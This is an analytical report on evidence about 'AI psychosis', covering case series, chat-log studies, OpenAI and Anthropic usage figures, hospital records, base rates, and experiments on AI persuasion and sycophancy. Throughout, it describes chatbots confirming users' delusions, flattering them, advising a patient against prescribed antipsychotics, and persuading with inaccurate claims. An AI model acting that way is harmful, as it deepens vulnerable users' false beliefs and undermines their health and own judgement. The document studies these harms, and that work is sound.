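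Doctors sometimes test whether a drug is causing a symptom by stopping it, then watching whether the symptom returns when the patient takes it again. Ms A's relapse after she went back to the chatbot doesn't work as a similar test, because she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep. Pierre and colleagues noted that ChatGPT's replies had done little to encourage her second set of delusions, which suggests that its role might be more coincidental than causal. For the first episode, they concluded from the chat logs that it had clearly helped the delusions to form. That seems right about what the delusions were about and how they grew, but it is much harder to know whether she would have become psychotic that week without the chatbot.

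### 185 reports from users and relatives

The largest case series of 2026 came from the Human Line Project, the support group that Etienne Brisson founded. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts that people sent to the group through a web form between August 2025 and February 2026. Brisson was a co-author, and two other co-authors had received OpenAI funding for unrelated research.

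Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 of the accounts, or 55 per cent, described delusions. In about half of these, the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Across all the accounts, 21 per cent mentioned hospital admission and 17 per cent mentioned job loss, and four relatives or friends reported a suicide. The raters agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present, since the accounts were often brief and did not always show how firmly someone had held a belief.

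Users wrote 95 of the accounts, and relatives, partners or friends wrote the other 90. The two groups gave quite different accounts.

| Reported feature | Users (95) | Relatives and others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Chatbot endorsed the user's beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |
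| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |

Each group seems to have reported what it could see. Users had read the conversations, while relatives had watched someone withdraw from the family. The forms also affected the answers. The relatives' form asked directly about isolation and had tick-boxes for "Psychosis" and "Delusions", but it did not ask about earlier diagnoses. The low figure in the last row is therefore uninformative, as is the overall figure of 32 per cent.

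Morrin and colleagues suggested that people in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, which would explain why relatives reported loss of insight more often. They also acknowledged that relatives may write in about the more severe cases. Parents in the 1970s also thought that their children could not see what had happened to them. The argument is stronger for delusions, because lack of insight is common during them and clinicians can assess it by examining the person. But the researchers had only the written accounts and could not verify any diagnosis, even for the 30 per cent of people who had reportedly seen a health professional. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as an early signal of possible harm, which cannot show how common such harm is or what caused it.

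### The four explanations applied to chatbot users

Existing conditions plainly account for part of what doctors are seeing. Ms A described a long-standing tendency to magical thinking, and more than half the users who wrote to the Human Line Project had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, though only 8 per cent had been diagnosed with psychosis. In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues (2026) searched patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and judged 28 patients to have psychosis linked to chatbot use. They rated the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 64 per cent of these cases. The chatbot rarely seemed to have set off new symptoms, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The rating system has not been clinically validated,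 and the raters could use only what doctors had happened to record.

Most of those 28 patients were in a first episode of psychosis. That doesn't show that the chatbot started it, because psychosis often develops gradually. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in its early stages are "hungry for answers" about their strange new experiences, and some of them would naturally put their questions to a chatbot. Another 28 patients at the same hospital had delusions about AI with no recorded use of a chatbot, so the subject of a delusion is poor evidence of its source.

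Third factors are also easy to find, and lack of sleep may be the most common. *Lost in Delusion (2026)* lists published cases with each person's earlier vulnerabilities. In one, a 30-year-old with no psychiatric history slept very little and exchanged more than 1,400 messages with a chatbot in 48 hours. In another, a man had taken hormones, slept little and once had a drug-induced psychosis.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took large amounts of psilocybin along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, then slept about five hours in six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected, and ChatGPT told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." He refused the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed, citing ChatGPT's advice against it. Shah and Morrin thought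 that drugs were the more likely cause of the episode. The chatbot's part is easier to trace in his refusal of treatment, which is a separate harm.

But lack of sleep may not always be a rival explanation. Ms A missed the first night's sleep because of her job, but she spent the second night talking to ChatGPT. If the conversation kept her awake and the lack of sleep helped make her psychotic, the chatbot contributed through the loss of sleep. In that case, a researcher who treated sleep only as a competing cause would underestimate the chatbot's effect.

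The third explanation, that the intervention caused the harm, was among the most damaging to Singer's evidence but is much weaker in the chatbot cases. Messages from Ms A and the man who had taken psilocybin show that both became deluded before any doctor saw them. Treatment or a family quarrel could still add to someone's distress or shape how they later explain the episode.

Readjustment could explain some of the grief and embarrassment that follow when a user has lost a companion as well as a belief, but it cannot explain delusions that appear in the middle of a conversation. Several of the outcomes reported to the Human Line Project are hard to date, and only 86 of the 185 accounts include a date for when the harm began. Isolation, for example, may follow heavy use of a chatbot or lead to it, and companionship was the most common reason for using one.

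These explanations can be true together. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that a user's beliefs and a chatbot's replies strengthen each other in a loop. A suspicious person writes suspicious messages, the chatbot adapts to them, and its replies seem to confirm the suspicion. If they are right, neither the illness nor the chatbot is solely responsible, since a chatbot might affect most people little but affect someone who was already becoming ill a good deal.

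### What chat logs add

Nobody recorded the conversations at Unification Church dinners, so psychologists and sociologists had to rely on what guests and members remembered, sometimes years later. A chat log preserves the actual words in order, so readers can check who first raised an idea, whether the chatbot contradicted it, and what the user wrote next.

Chat logs can also correct a one-sided story. ChatGPT gave the man in Shah and Morrin's report some sensible advice, including to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Ms A received warnings, and she had asked for magical realism. These details make it harder to describe either of them as a passive victim, but they also make the later messages look worse, because the chatbot went on to encourage beliefs it had earlier questioned.

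Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. They defined 28 labels for user and chatbot behaviours, had a language model apply them, and checked a sample by hand. The chatbot attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of its messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a conscious version of one of the characters.

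Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so their sample cannot show how often intense conversations lead to delusion. They also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. If such users receive just as much flattery, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded. Conversations lasted longer after romantic messages, but this may be because people who are already absorbed both write more romantically and stay longer.

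Logs also leave out most of a person's life. The 19 sets contain no medical diagnoses and often include only part of a user's history with chatbots. Shah and Morrin could not rule out that their patient had asked for enthusiastic replies in another chat they never saw. A transcript doesn't record whether someone has slept or taken drugs, and it may not reveal whether a user who writes about parallel universes is playing or serious. Above all, it doesn't show what the person would have believed that week without a chatbot.

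### Where the label comes from

Deprogrammed members learned from the people who had removed them to call their experience brainwashing. Chatbot users can learn the term "AI psychosis" from many places, though *An Echo Chamber of One (2026)* notes that it has spread mainly through the media. Doctors do not recognise it as a diagnosis, and the philosophical critique *Rethinking AI Psychosis (2026)* questions whether it names anything new. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, expected a wave of patients after reading the news stories. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), that what he saw in clinics and emergency departments looked very different.

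A glossary for reporters shows how a loose term can come to be treated much like a diagnosis. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *AI Psychosis* lists symptoms including lack of sleep, grandiose ideas, not going to work and "feeling stuck in a feedback loop". The first three would fit mania from any cause, but the last is a theory about the cause, presented as a symptom. A reader who recognises himself in the first three may well accept the fourth.

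Lawyers and support groups have their own reasons to use such language. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that included claims of delusions, addiction and suicide, and lawyers in such cases have to argue that the product caused the harm. Support groups offer people who feel foolish an explanation that does not blame them. That explanation can be kind, and even correct, but it resembles the one the brainwashing theory offered to converts who came home.

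The resemblance has limits, because nobody locks up chatbot users until they agree that a chatbot deceived them. Doctors did detain the man who had taken psilocybin, but they diagnosed mania brought on by drugs, and he later blamed the chatbot only partly, calling his illness a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". However, his carers had taught him about the limits of AI advice, and he wrote in his own account that technology had "amplified" his vulnerability, a word that clinicians often use for such cases. He may have borrowed the word or simply found that it fitted.

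The sources of evidence also overlap. The Human Line Project supplied the 185 accounts and some of the 19 sets of chat logs. Journalists referred other users to Moore and colleagues, and some of those users had already appeared in well-known news stories. One person's experience could therefore appear in a newspaper, a support group and a scientific paper, and look like three separate pieces of evidence.

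Publicity may have affected the dates. In most of the 86 accounts that included a date, the reported start of the harm fell between April and September 2025. That fits the release in April of a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI itself called too sycophantic, but it also fits the first widely read articles about chatbot delusions, which came out in May and June and may have prompted people to recognise or report what had happened to them. Researchers could test how much the label matters by repeating, with chatbot users, the comparison that Wright and Lewis made among former members. They would ask users who had joined a support group and users who had simply stopped to describe their experience in their own words.

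### Why testimony still matters

None of this is a good reason to ignore what people say about themselves. The man in Shah and Morrin's report explained that he trusted ChatGPT because it had been reliable at home and at work for years, and that he grew attached to it partly because it could always reply. Logs and hospital records would not have revealed either reason. Moore and colleagues argue that giving people words for a harm allows more of them to come forward and get help. Those words may also influence what people remember, but some people would never have spoken without them.

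Rejecting all testimony would also have left the sympathisers with little evidence of their own. The studies of voluntary leavers relied on former members' accounts of themselves, just as Singer's interviews did, but had the advantage of covering people she had mostly missed.

It helps to separate what a witness saw from what the witness concluded. Molko and Leal said that recruiters had at first hidden their connection to the Unification Church. Someone who has been deprogrammed can still be right about that, and other guests could confirm it. Their claim that the Church had taken away their capacity to choose was an interpretation, which a deprogrammer could influence much more easily. Similarly, a chatbot user may accurately report what she read and how many nights she stayed up, but be a poor judge of whether she would have become ill anyway. An interviewer can ask what happened before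 asking what caused it, and can record who first suggested that a chatbot was to blame.

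## Counting everyone exposed: church workshops and chatbot usage data

Former members' accounts of their own experiences could not show how many other people had attended the same lectures without joining. Over nearly seven years, Eileen Barker attended Unification Church workshops and questioned members, former members and their families. In 1979 she studied more than 1,000 people who had gone to a workshop, including those who did not join. Fewer than 10 per cent joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 per cent were still members after two years.

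The American Psychological Association and its 23 co-signers, including Barker, relied on these figures in their 1987 brief. They also cited a 1980 study by the psychiatrist Marc Galanter, in which fewer than 9 per cent joined for more than a week and fewer than 6 per cent stayed for more than a year. Margaret Singer herself had accepted in a 1984 deposition that such figures were generally right.

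The percentages depend on where the counting starts. Committed members make up about 4 per cent of workshop guests, who had already accepted at least one invitation. Of everyone who visited one of the Church's centres, fewer than one in 200 remained in the movement two years later. Both figures are correct, and they count much the same few people.

The figures also give some indication of how hard it was to leave. If ten guests in a hundred joined and four remained after two years, six of every ten recruits left within that time. On Galanter's figures, about a third left within a year. These fractions are rough, because the published percentages are upper limits, but they count against any theory that the group made its recruits unable to leave. They are easier to reconcile with Benjamin Zablocki's theory, because he could say that leaving was fairly easy in the first months and became unbearable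 only later, for the few who stayed.

Barker also compared members with guests who had declined to join, people who had left, and control groups of similar background who had never been involved. The guests who declined are an especially useful comparison because they had attended the same workshops. If the workshop alone turned people into members, the guests who joined should have been much like those who didn't. If it worked by preying on fragile people, the joiners should have seemed more fragile than everyone else. Barker found instead that the guests who looked most vulnerable to persuasion tended not to join. This counts against the idea that the workshops preyed on fragile people, although recruiters may have discouraged guests who seemed troubled, and Barker could compare only the traits she had thought to measure.

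### The beggar and the mugger

The brief based a general test of coercion on these numbers. It compared a beggar, whom most people walk past, with a mugger holding a knife, whom most people pay. Judge Jensen used the same comparison three years later. On this view, coercion is a feature of the situation, and it is stronger the more the situation narrows what most people do. At least nine in ten workshop guests leave without joining, so by this test the workshop is much closer to begging than to mugging.

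The argument is a good reply to Singer. She and the psychiatrist Samuel Benson had described the Church as using affection, flattery, lectures, singing and constant company on every guest. If these methods were enough to remove a person's choice, far more guests should have joined. Barker's figures are also stronger evidence because the guests were already interested enough to come.

The test works less well as a definition of coercion. Suppose a stranger on the same street hands out fifty-dollar notes. Nearly everyone takes one, so the situation narrows behaviour about as much as the knife does, but nobody has been forced. Now suppose a blackmailer writes to a thousand married people and threatens to reveal an affair. Most have no affair to reveal and throw the letter away, but twenty pay. On average the letter has as little effect as the beggar, yet the blackmailer has coerced those twenty.

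An average can hide such a group. If 50 of 1,000 guests are so susceptible that 48 of them join, and 52 of the other 950 also join, the overall rate is 10 per cent. The rate would be about the same if every guest had a one-in-ten chance of joining. But the workshop is nearly irresistible to some guests in the first case and mildly persuasive to all of them in the second. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need a trait that identifies the susceptible guests before any of them join.

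The signatories conceded that if experts could define a subgroup by its traits and show that its members typically joined, it might under some circumstances be possible to call the process coercive for that subgroup. Singer and Benson had not tried to define one. The signatories added that even a successful attempt would not justify making the Church pay damages, because the common trait might be a questing nature or a desire for community, and joining might then be a reasonable decision. They cited a 1979 study in which Ungerleider and Wellisch tested more than 50 members of such groups and found no sign that they were less able to make sound judgements. The one trait the members seemed to share was "strong ideological hunger". The signatories thought a court should consider intervening only if the shared trait called for special protection.

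Extending this reasoning to chatbots is an inference, but it gives companies a weaker defence than it gave the Church, because people with a tendency to psychosis plausibly need protection in a way that people drawn to large questions do not. Clinicians can also partly recognise that tendency in advance.

### What the companies have counted

Outside researchers can't observe millions of private chatbot conversations the way Barker could sit in on a workshop, so they depend on the companies that run the chatbots, which hold the records, choose the categories and decide what to publish.

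The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, about 0.15 per cent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The newsletter Platformer applied these shares to a total of 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups, with some overlap. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme, traces the 800 million figure to OpenAI's chief executive.

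To label the conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of distress, reviewed them with outside clinicians, and looked for matching conversations in real traffic. It gave no error rate for this labelling. It reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were suitable, not whether a user was ill.

Small errors matter a great deal when an event is rare, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. With 800 million users, a detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would flag 400,000 people even if none of them were ill, and that is most of the published total. The detector will also miss people. Someone convinced of having discovered a new physics may ask only for help formatting the equations. Nobody outside the company can tell which kind of error is larger.

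The weekly figure is also hard to convert into a yearly one. The total for the year could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people appeared every week, to about 29 million, if different people appeared each week. Many of those people would have been ill before they opened an account. OpenAI remarked that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so a service with more users will include more people who have them.

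OpenAI could have learned something about causes from an update it had just made to its default model. It estimated that the update had cut unsuitable replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65 per cent. If the earlier replies had been producing delusions, fewer users should have developed new ones over the following months. A series of estimates from before and after the update would have been far more informative than the single figure OpenAI published for each problem. OpenAI also warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

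Anthropic's data are more detailed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Of the four authors, only Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. One version of Claude discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger version then rated the rest on a four-step scale: none, mild, moderate or severe.

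The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, which occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The category covers cases in which Claude confirmed a delusion or, rarely, made up information. In the worst examples, users described being watched or followed and asked "am I crazy?", and Claude gave replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". More often, the doubtful belief was about what another person was thinking or feeling. Moderate or severe problems of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

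Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, which most still held. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In another 0.018 per cent, users had taken an action they seemed to regret, typically sending a message that Claude had drafted, and some wrote "It wasn't me" afterwards.

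The researchers compared Claude's ratings with human ones and found that more than 95 per cent fell within one step of the human rating. But on a four-step scale, a program that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one step unless the human rating was "severe". The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well Claude recognises severe cases, which are the ones that matter here. The first filter also removed at least a tenth of the conversations that should have gone forward. When Claude was supposed to find people who treated it as an authority, it also mistakenly flagged people who made it call *them* "Master".

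The researchers think their figures for real harm are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. This is likely, but false alarms raise the figures. One false alarm in every 2,000 conversations would be enough to produce the whole 0.048 per cent.

These figures also count conversations, not people. Someone who returns every night is counted many times, and a delusion that grows over fifty separate chats may not look severe in any of them. The study found more of the other problems in conversations with more vulnerable or more attached users, which suggests that susceptibility matters. But the same model rated both the users' susceptibility and the other problems from the same transcripts, and a frightened message about surveillance could easily raise both ratings.

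A second set of data covers a longer period, because Anthropic keeps conversations for longer when users rate them with a thumbs up or down. In more than 500,000 of these conversations, the share with moderate or severe problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. Newer models, a different mix of users and a greater willingness to confide in Claude could each explain the rise. The researchers also found that users gave the problematic conversations a thumbs up more often than average, so a count of complaints would miss most of them.

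### Hospital records

Hospitals can supply diagnoses, which the companies lack. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vanderbilt treated 215,712 people for mental health problems between December 2022 and April 2026. Chatbot use seemed to have worsened psychosis in 28 of them, or 0.013 per cent. Two raters agreed on 86.1 per cent of classifications, and a third settled the rest.

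The Vanderbilt study also has a small comparison group of 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes. Only 3 of these 17 were in a first episode, compared with 17 of the 28. This fits the idea that risk is particularly high early in the illness, but it may also reflect what doctors write down. A psychiatrist asks a newly ill patient about everything that has happened lately, but has little reason to record a long-standing patient's harmless chatbot use.

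In Denmark, psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, calls this "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, but stresses that it does not prove causation. He is surely right that the records miss a lot. The notes mentioned a chatbot for only 126 patients, and half of the patients were 27 or younger, so most chatbot use must have gone unrecorded, including harmless and helpful use. Of those 126 patients, 32 had used a chatbot in ways that might have helped them, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

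| Who or what the researchers counted | What they looked for | Rate | Who applied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users active in one week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | OpenAI's own system |
| Claude conversations over eight days | Severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% | Claude |
| Danish psychiatric patients over 33 months | Chatbot use that might have done harm | 0.07% | Two researchers reading notes |
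| Vanderbilt mental health patients over 40 months | Psychosis that chatbot use had worsened | 0.013% | Two researchers reading notes, with a tiebreaker |

Three of the four rates are almost equal, but this is a coincidence, as they are shares of users, conversations and patients over periods from a week to nearly three years. Bergson and colleagues wrote that their 0.013 per cent "converges" with OpenAI's figures, which include an estimate that 0.01 per cent of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. But a share of patients over nearly three years cannot confirm a share of messages.

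### How many cases coincidence would produce

Hardly anyone joins the Unification Church without meeting its members, so Barker could assume that the movement had influenced everyone who joined, and count the recruits. But people also develop delusions without chatbots, so any count of deluded users includes some who would have become ill anyway. To estimate how many, researchers need the base rate, which is how often delusions occur in a population regardless of chatbot use.

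Pooling 177 studies, epidemiologists put the incidence of psychotic disorders at 26.6 new cases per 100,000 adults a year, with a margin of error from 22.0 to 31.7. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that almost a billion people use ChatGPT. Suppose that a billion people use a chatbot, that they become ill at the ordinary rate, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone's mind. The expected number of new cases among them is

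1,000,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 = 266,000 a year,

or about 730 a day. The margin of error gives a range from 220,000 to 317,000. The true range is wider, because rates differ a good deal between places and between age groups, and chatbot users are not a cross-section of humanity.

Many of these people would have used the chatbot in the week they fell ill, and some would have talked to it about what was happening to them. If one user in a hundred spent hours a day with it, about 2,660 of the new cases each year would be heavy users, and each of them could have a transcript full of strange ideas. Newspapers and support groups could find hundreds of true and harrowing stories even if the chatbot had caused none of the illnesses.

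The answer also depends heavily on what counts as a case. Milder psychotic experiences, such as a passing hallucination or a spell of suspicion, are much more common than psychotic disorders. About 2.3 people in 100 have such an experience for the first time in a given year, which would be 23 million among a billion users. Comparing reports of "AI psychosis" with a base rate is valid only if both use the same threshold, and the threshold is seldom clear in reports from the public.

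Coincidence is enough to explain why the known cases exist, but chatbots could still be causing very serious harm. If they raised the incidence of psychosis by a tenth, there would be 26,600 extra cases a year. A hospital that normally saw 100 first episodes a year would then see about 110, and its doctors would notice nothing unusual, because a count of that size often varies by ten from one year to the next.

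### Relative risk and the attributable fraction

Researchers compare rates to separate an effect from coincidence. Relative risk (RR) is the rate of an outcome among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people. If 40 of every 100,000 heavy chatbot users became psychotic in a year, compared with 20 of every 100,000 similar people who did not use chatbots, the relative risk would be 2.

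From this number one can work out what share of the cases among exposed people is due to the exposure. Take a group of exposed people in which one case would have occurred anyway. With a relative risk of RR, the group has RR cases, so the exposure has added RR − 1 of them. The added cases as a share of all the cases are

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR.

The table applies this to a billion users with a base rate of 266,000 cases a year.

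| Relative risk | Cases a year | Extra cases | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 292,600 | 26,600 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 399,000 | 133,000 | 33% |
| 2 | 532,000 | 266,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 798,000 | 532,000 | 67% |

In most civil lawsuits, a claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a court knows only that a claimant used the product and became ill. Her case is like one drawn at random from all users' cases, so the probability that it is one of the extra cases equals the attributable fraction. That fraction passes 50 per cent exactly when the relative risk passes 2. For this reason, some American courts have treated a doubled risk as an important threshold in claims about drugs and chemicals.

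If the relative risk were 1.1, the chatbot would cause 26,600 illnesses a year, but under the rule no claimant could win on the statistics alone, because each would have only a 9 per cent chance of having been made ill by the chatbot. A regulator could still act on the figure, because regulators don't need to know which patients the chatbot made ill.

None of the counts above gives a relative risk. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have their users' diagnoses or a comparison group of similar people who don't use chatbots, and the hospitals have only scattered notes about their patients' chatbot use. To calculate a relative risk, researchers would have to link the companies' usage records to health records, with users' consent, and compare people who were alike before any of them started using chatbots.

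### Where the doubling rule fails

The rule assumes that the exposure caused the difference in rates. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 completed a screening questionnaire for early signs of psychosis. People with high scores were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot. But among those who had, 22 per cent of the high scorers used one several times a day, compared with 10 per cent of the rest.

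Read in the other direction, the same answers could look like evidence of harm. Of the people who used a chatbot several times a day, 47 per cent had high scores, compared with 26 per cent of less frequent users, a ratio of 1.8. A careless reader might call that a relative risk and conclude that the chatbot had nearly doubled the danger. But Buck and Maheux asked everyone only once, so their survey cannot show which came first. High scorers were also more likely to turn to chatbots for emotional support, and it is easy to imagine a frightened or lonely person doing so. If symptoms lead to heavy use, a study of heavy users could find a relative risk above 2 for a chatbot that harms nobody. (A high score is also far from an illness: 28 per cent of the sample had one.)

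Averages cause the same problem here as they did with Barker's guests. Suppose that 266 of a million users would become psychotic in a year without chatbots, and that 66 of those cases come from a susceptible group of 10,000. If chatbots triple the risk in that group and don't affect anyone else, cases in the group rise from 66 to 198, and the total rises from 266 to 398. Two thirds of the cases in the susceptible group are then due to the chatbot, and none of the others are, but the overall relative risk is only 1.5, which suggests that every claimant should lose. According to the 1987 brief, nobody had defined such a susceptible subgroup. With chatbots, researchers might define it by family history or earlier symptoms, as long as they did so before looking at who became ill.

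Relative risk can also understate harm if chatbots only bring illness forward. Suppose people who would have had a first episode next spring have it this autumn instead. Over ten years the number of patients would hardly change and the relative risk would be close to 1, although each of them would have lost half a year of health. The attributable fraction can leave out cases in which the chatbot played a real part. For example, a chatbot may have kept a man awake until he became psychotic, when lack of sleep would have made him psychotic that month anyway. The attributable fraction excludes him because he is not an extra case.

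A court usually also knows details of the claimant's own case. If her chat log shows that she was writing about voices on the first evening, the chatbot probably did not start her illness, whatever the relative risk. If it shows a year of ordinary questions and then three weeks in which the chatbot endorsed each new suspicion, the chatbot is more likely to have started it, though how much more likely depends on her sleep, her drug use and other things missing from the log. For some harms the base rate hardly matters. People who sent a former partner a message that Claude wrote word for word can tell where the wording came from without incidence figures.

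## Controlled experiments on what chatbots do to beliefs and feelings

A randomised experiment provides the comparison group that usage records and hospital notes lack. Researchers assign people to groups by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference.

Researchers could not have studied religious conversion this way, because they may not order a student to leave college and join a commune, and someone assigned to join at random would hardly be a convert. They could perhaps have invited people to workshops at random, but on Eileen Barker's figures, 1,000 guests would have produced fewer than 40 members two years later.

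A chatbot's influence is easier to test than a commune's because researchers can have thousands of people talk to the same program, change only its instructions, and record every word. Ethics committees are also much more likely to approve an experiment that involves a ten-minute conversation than one that requires people to live in a commune for two years.

### Political opinions and conspiracy theories

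The largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a language model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. They ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points.

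Extra training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51 per cent. Of the eight strategies in the models' instructions, supplying facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. That counts against Rebecca Lemov's idea of hyper-persuasion, at least in its simplest form. But the models had only a participant's opinions and some basic personal details, much less than a companion bot collects in a year.

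As the models became more persuasive, they became less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people, though, because a model told to fabricate information made slightly more of them but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues clearly measured influence, but they did not try to measure harm. Whether the influence was legitimate depended on whether a given participant had been given sound evidence or invented figures.

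Similar conversations can also correct mistaken beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in Science in 2024 that dialogues with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) follows up on that work. Its participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible, explained what had led them to believe it, and rated their confidence. They then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4, which was given different instructions for each group.

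*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports using the same method to promote conspiracy theories. The researchers asked people for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued either for it or against it. They chose undecided people because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. The models could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, so a change of belief alone doesn't show whether the influence was legitimate.

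Later experiments compared chatbots with skilled people and measured what participants did as well as what they thought. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI systems against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points and the debaters by about 8. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as debaters who had received extra coaching, it no longer outperformed them, which suggests that its advantage came from how much information it could supply. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on behaviour, including petition signing, from conversations that averaged seven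 minutes.

Most of the influence faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, about 14 per cent of the effect on attitudes remained after a median of ten months, and the effect on donations had disappeared by four and a half months.

### A shift of a few points and an overridden will

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human persuader. That is a remarkable number of changed minds for conversations of about 14 minutes, but about half of the opponents still did not support the position. If the conversations had taken away people's power to decide, they should have ended up near the model's position wherever they had started.

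A small average shift can matter across a population. Suppose, for illustration, that people's agreement with a policy follows a bell curve centred on 50, with about two thirds of them between 25 and 75. The table shows what would happen if everyone moved by 9.4 points and kept two fifths of that change a month later.

| | Average agreement | People above 50, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 50 | 50 |
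| Straight afterwards | 59.4 | 65 |
| A month later | 53.8 | 56 |

Nobody in this example has moved far, but 15 in every 100 people have crossed the midpoint because many were already close to it. Elections work in much the same way. If ten million people talked with a partisan chatbot and one in a hundred switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by 200,000 votes, since each switch means one vote fewer for one candidate and one more for the other.

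The real-world effect would be smaller if rival chatbots argued for both candidates. It would also depend on people choosing to have such conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that many would sit through a long, fact-heavy political discussion outside a survey. Even so, a chatbot could affect an election by changing a great many people slightly. This differs from the concern about new religions, which parents feared would change a few people completely.

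### Flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied flattery about people's own conduct. They first gave 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice and accounts of questionable behaviour. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done 49 per cent more often than people did. The models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of disputes where members of an online forum had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

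The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Compared with people whose model disapproved, those whose model endorsed their behaviour rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

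In another experiment, participants read a reply that supposedly came from either a person or an AI. They trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it affected their judgement just as much.

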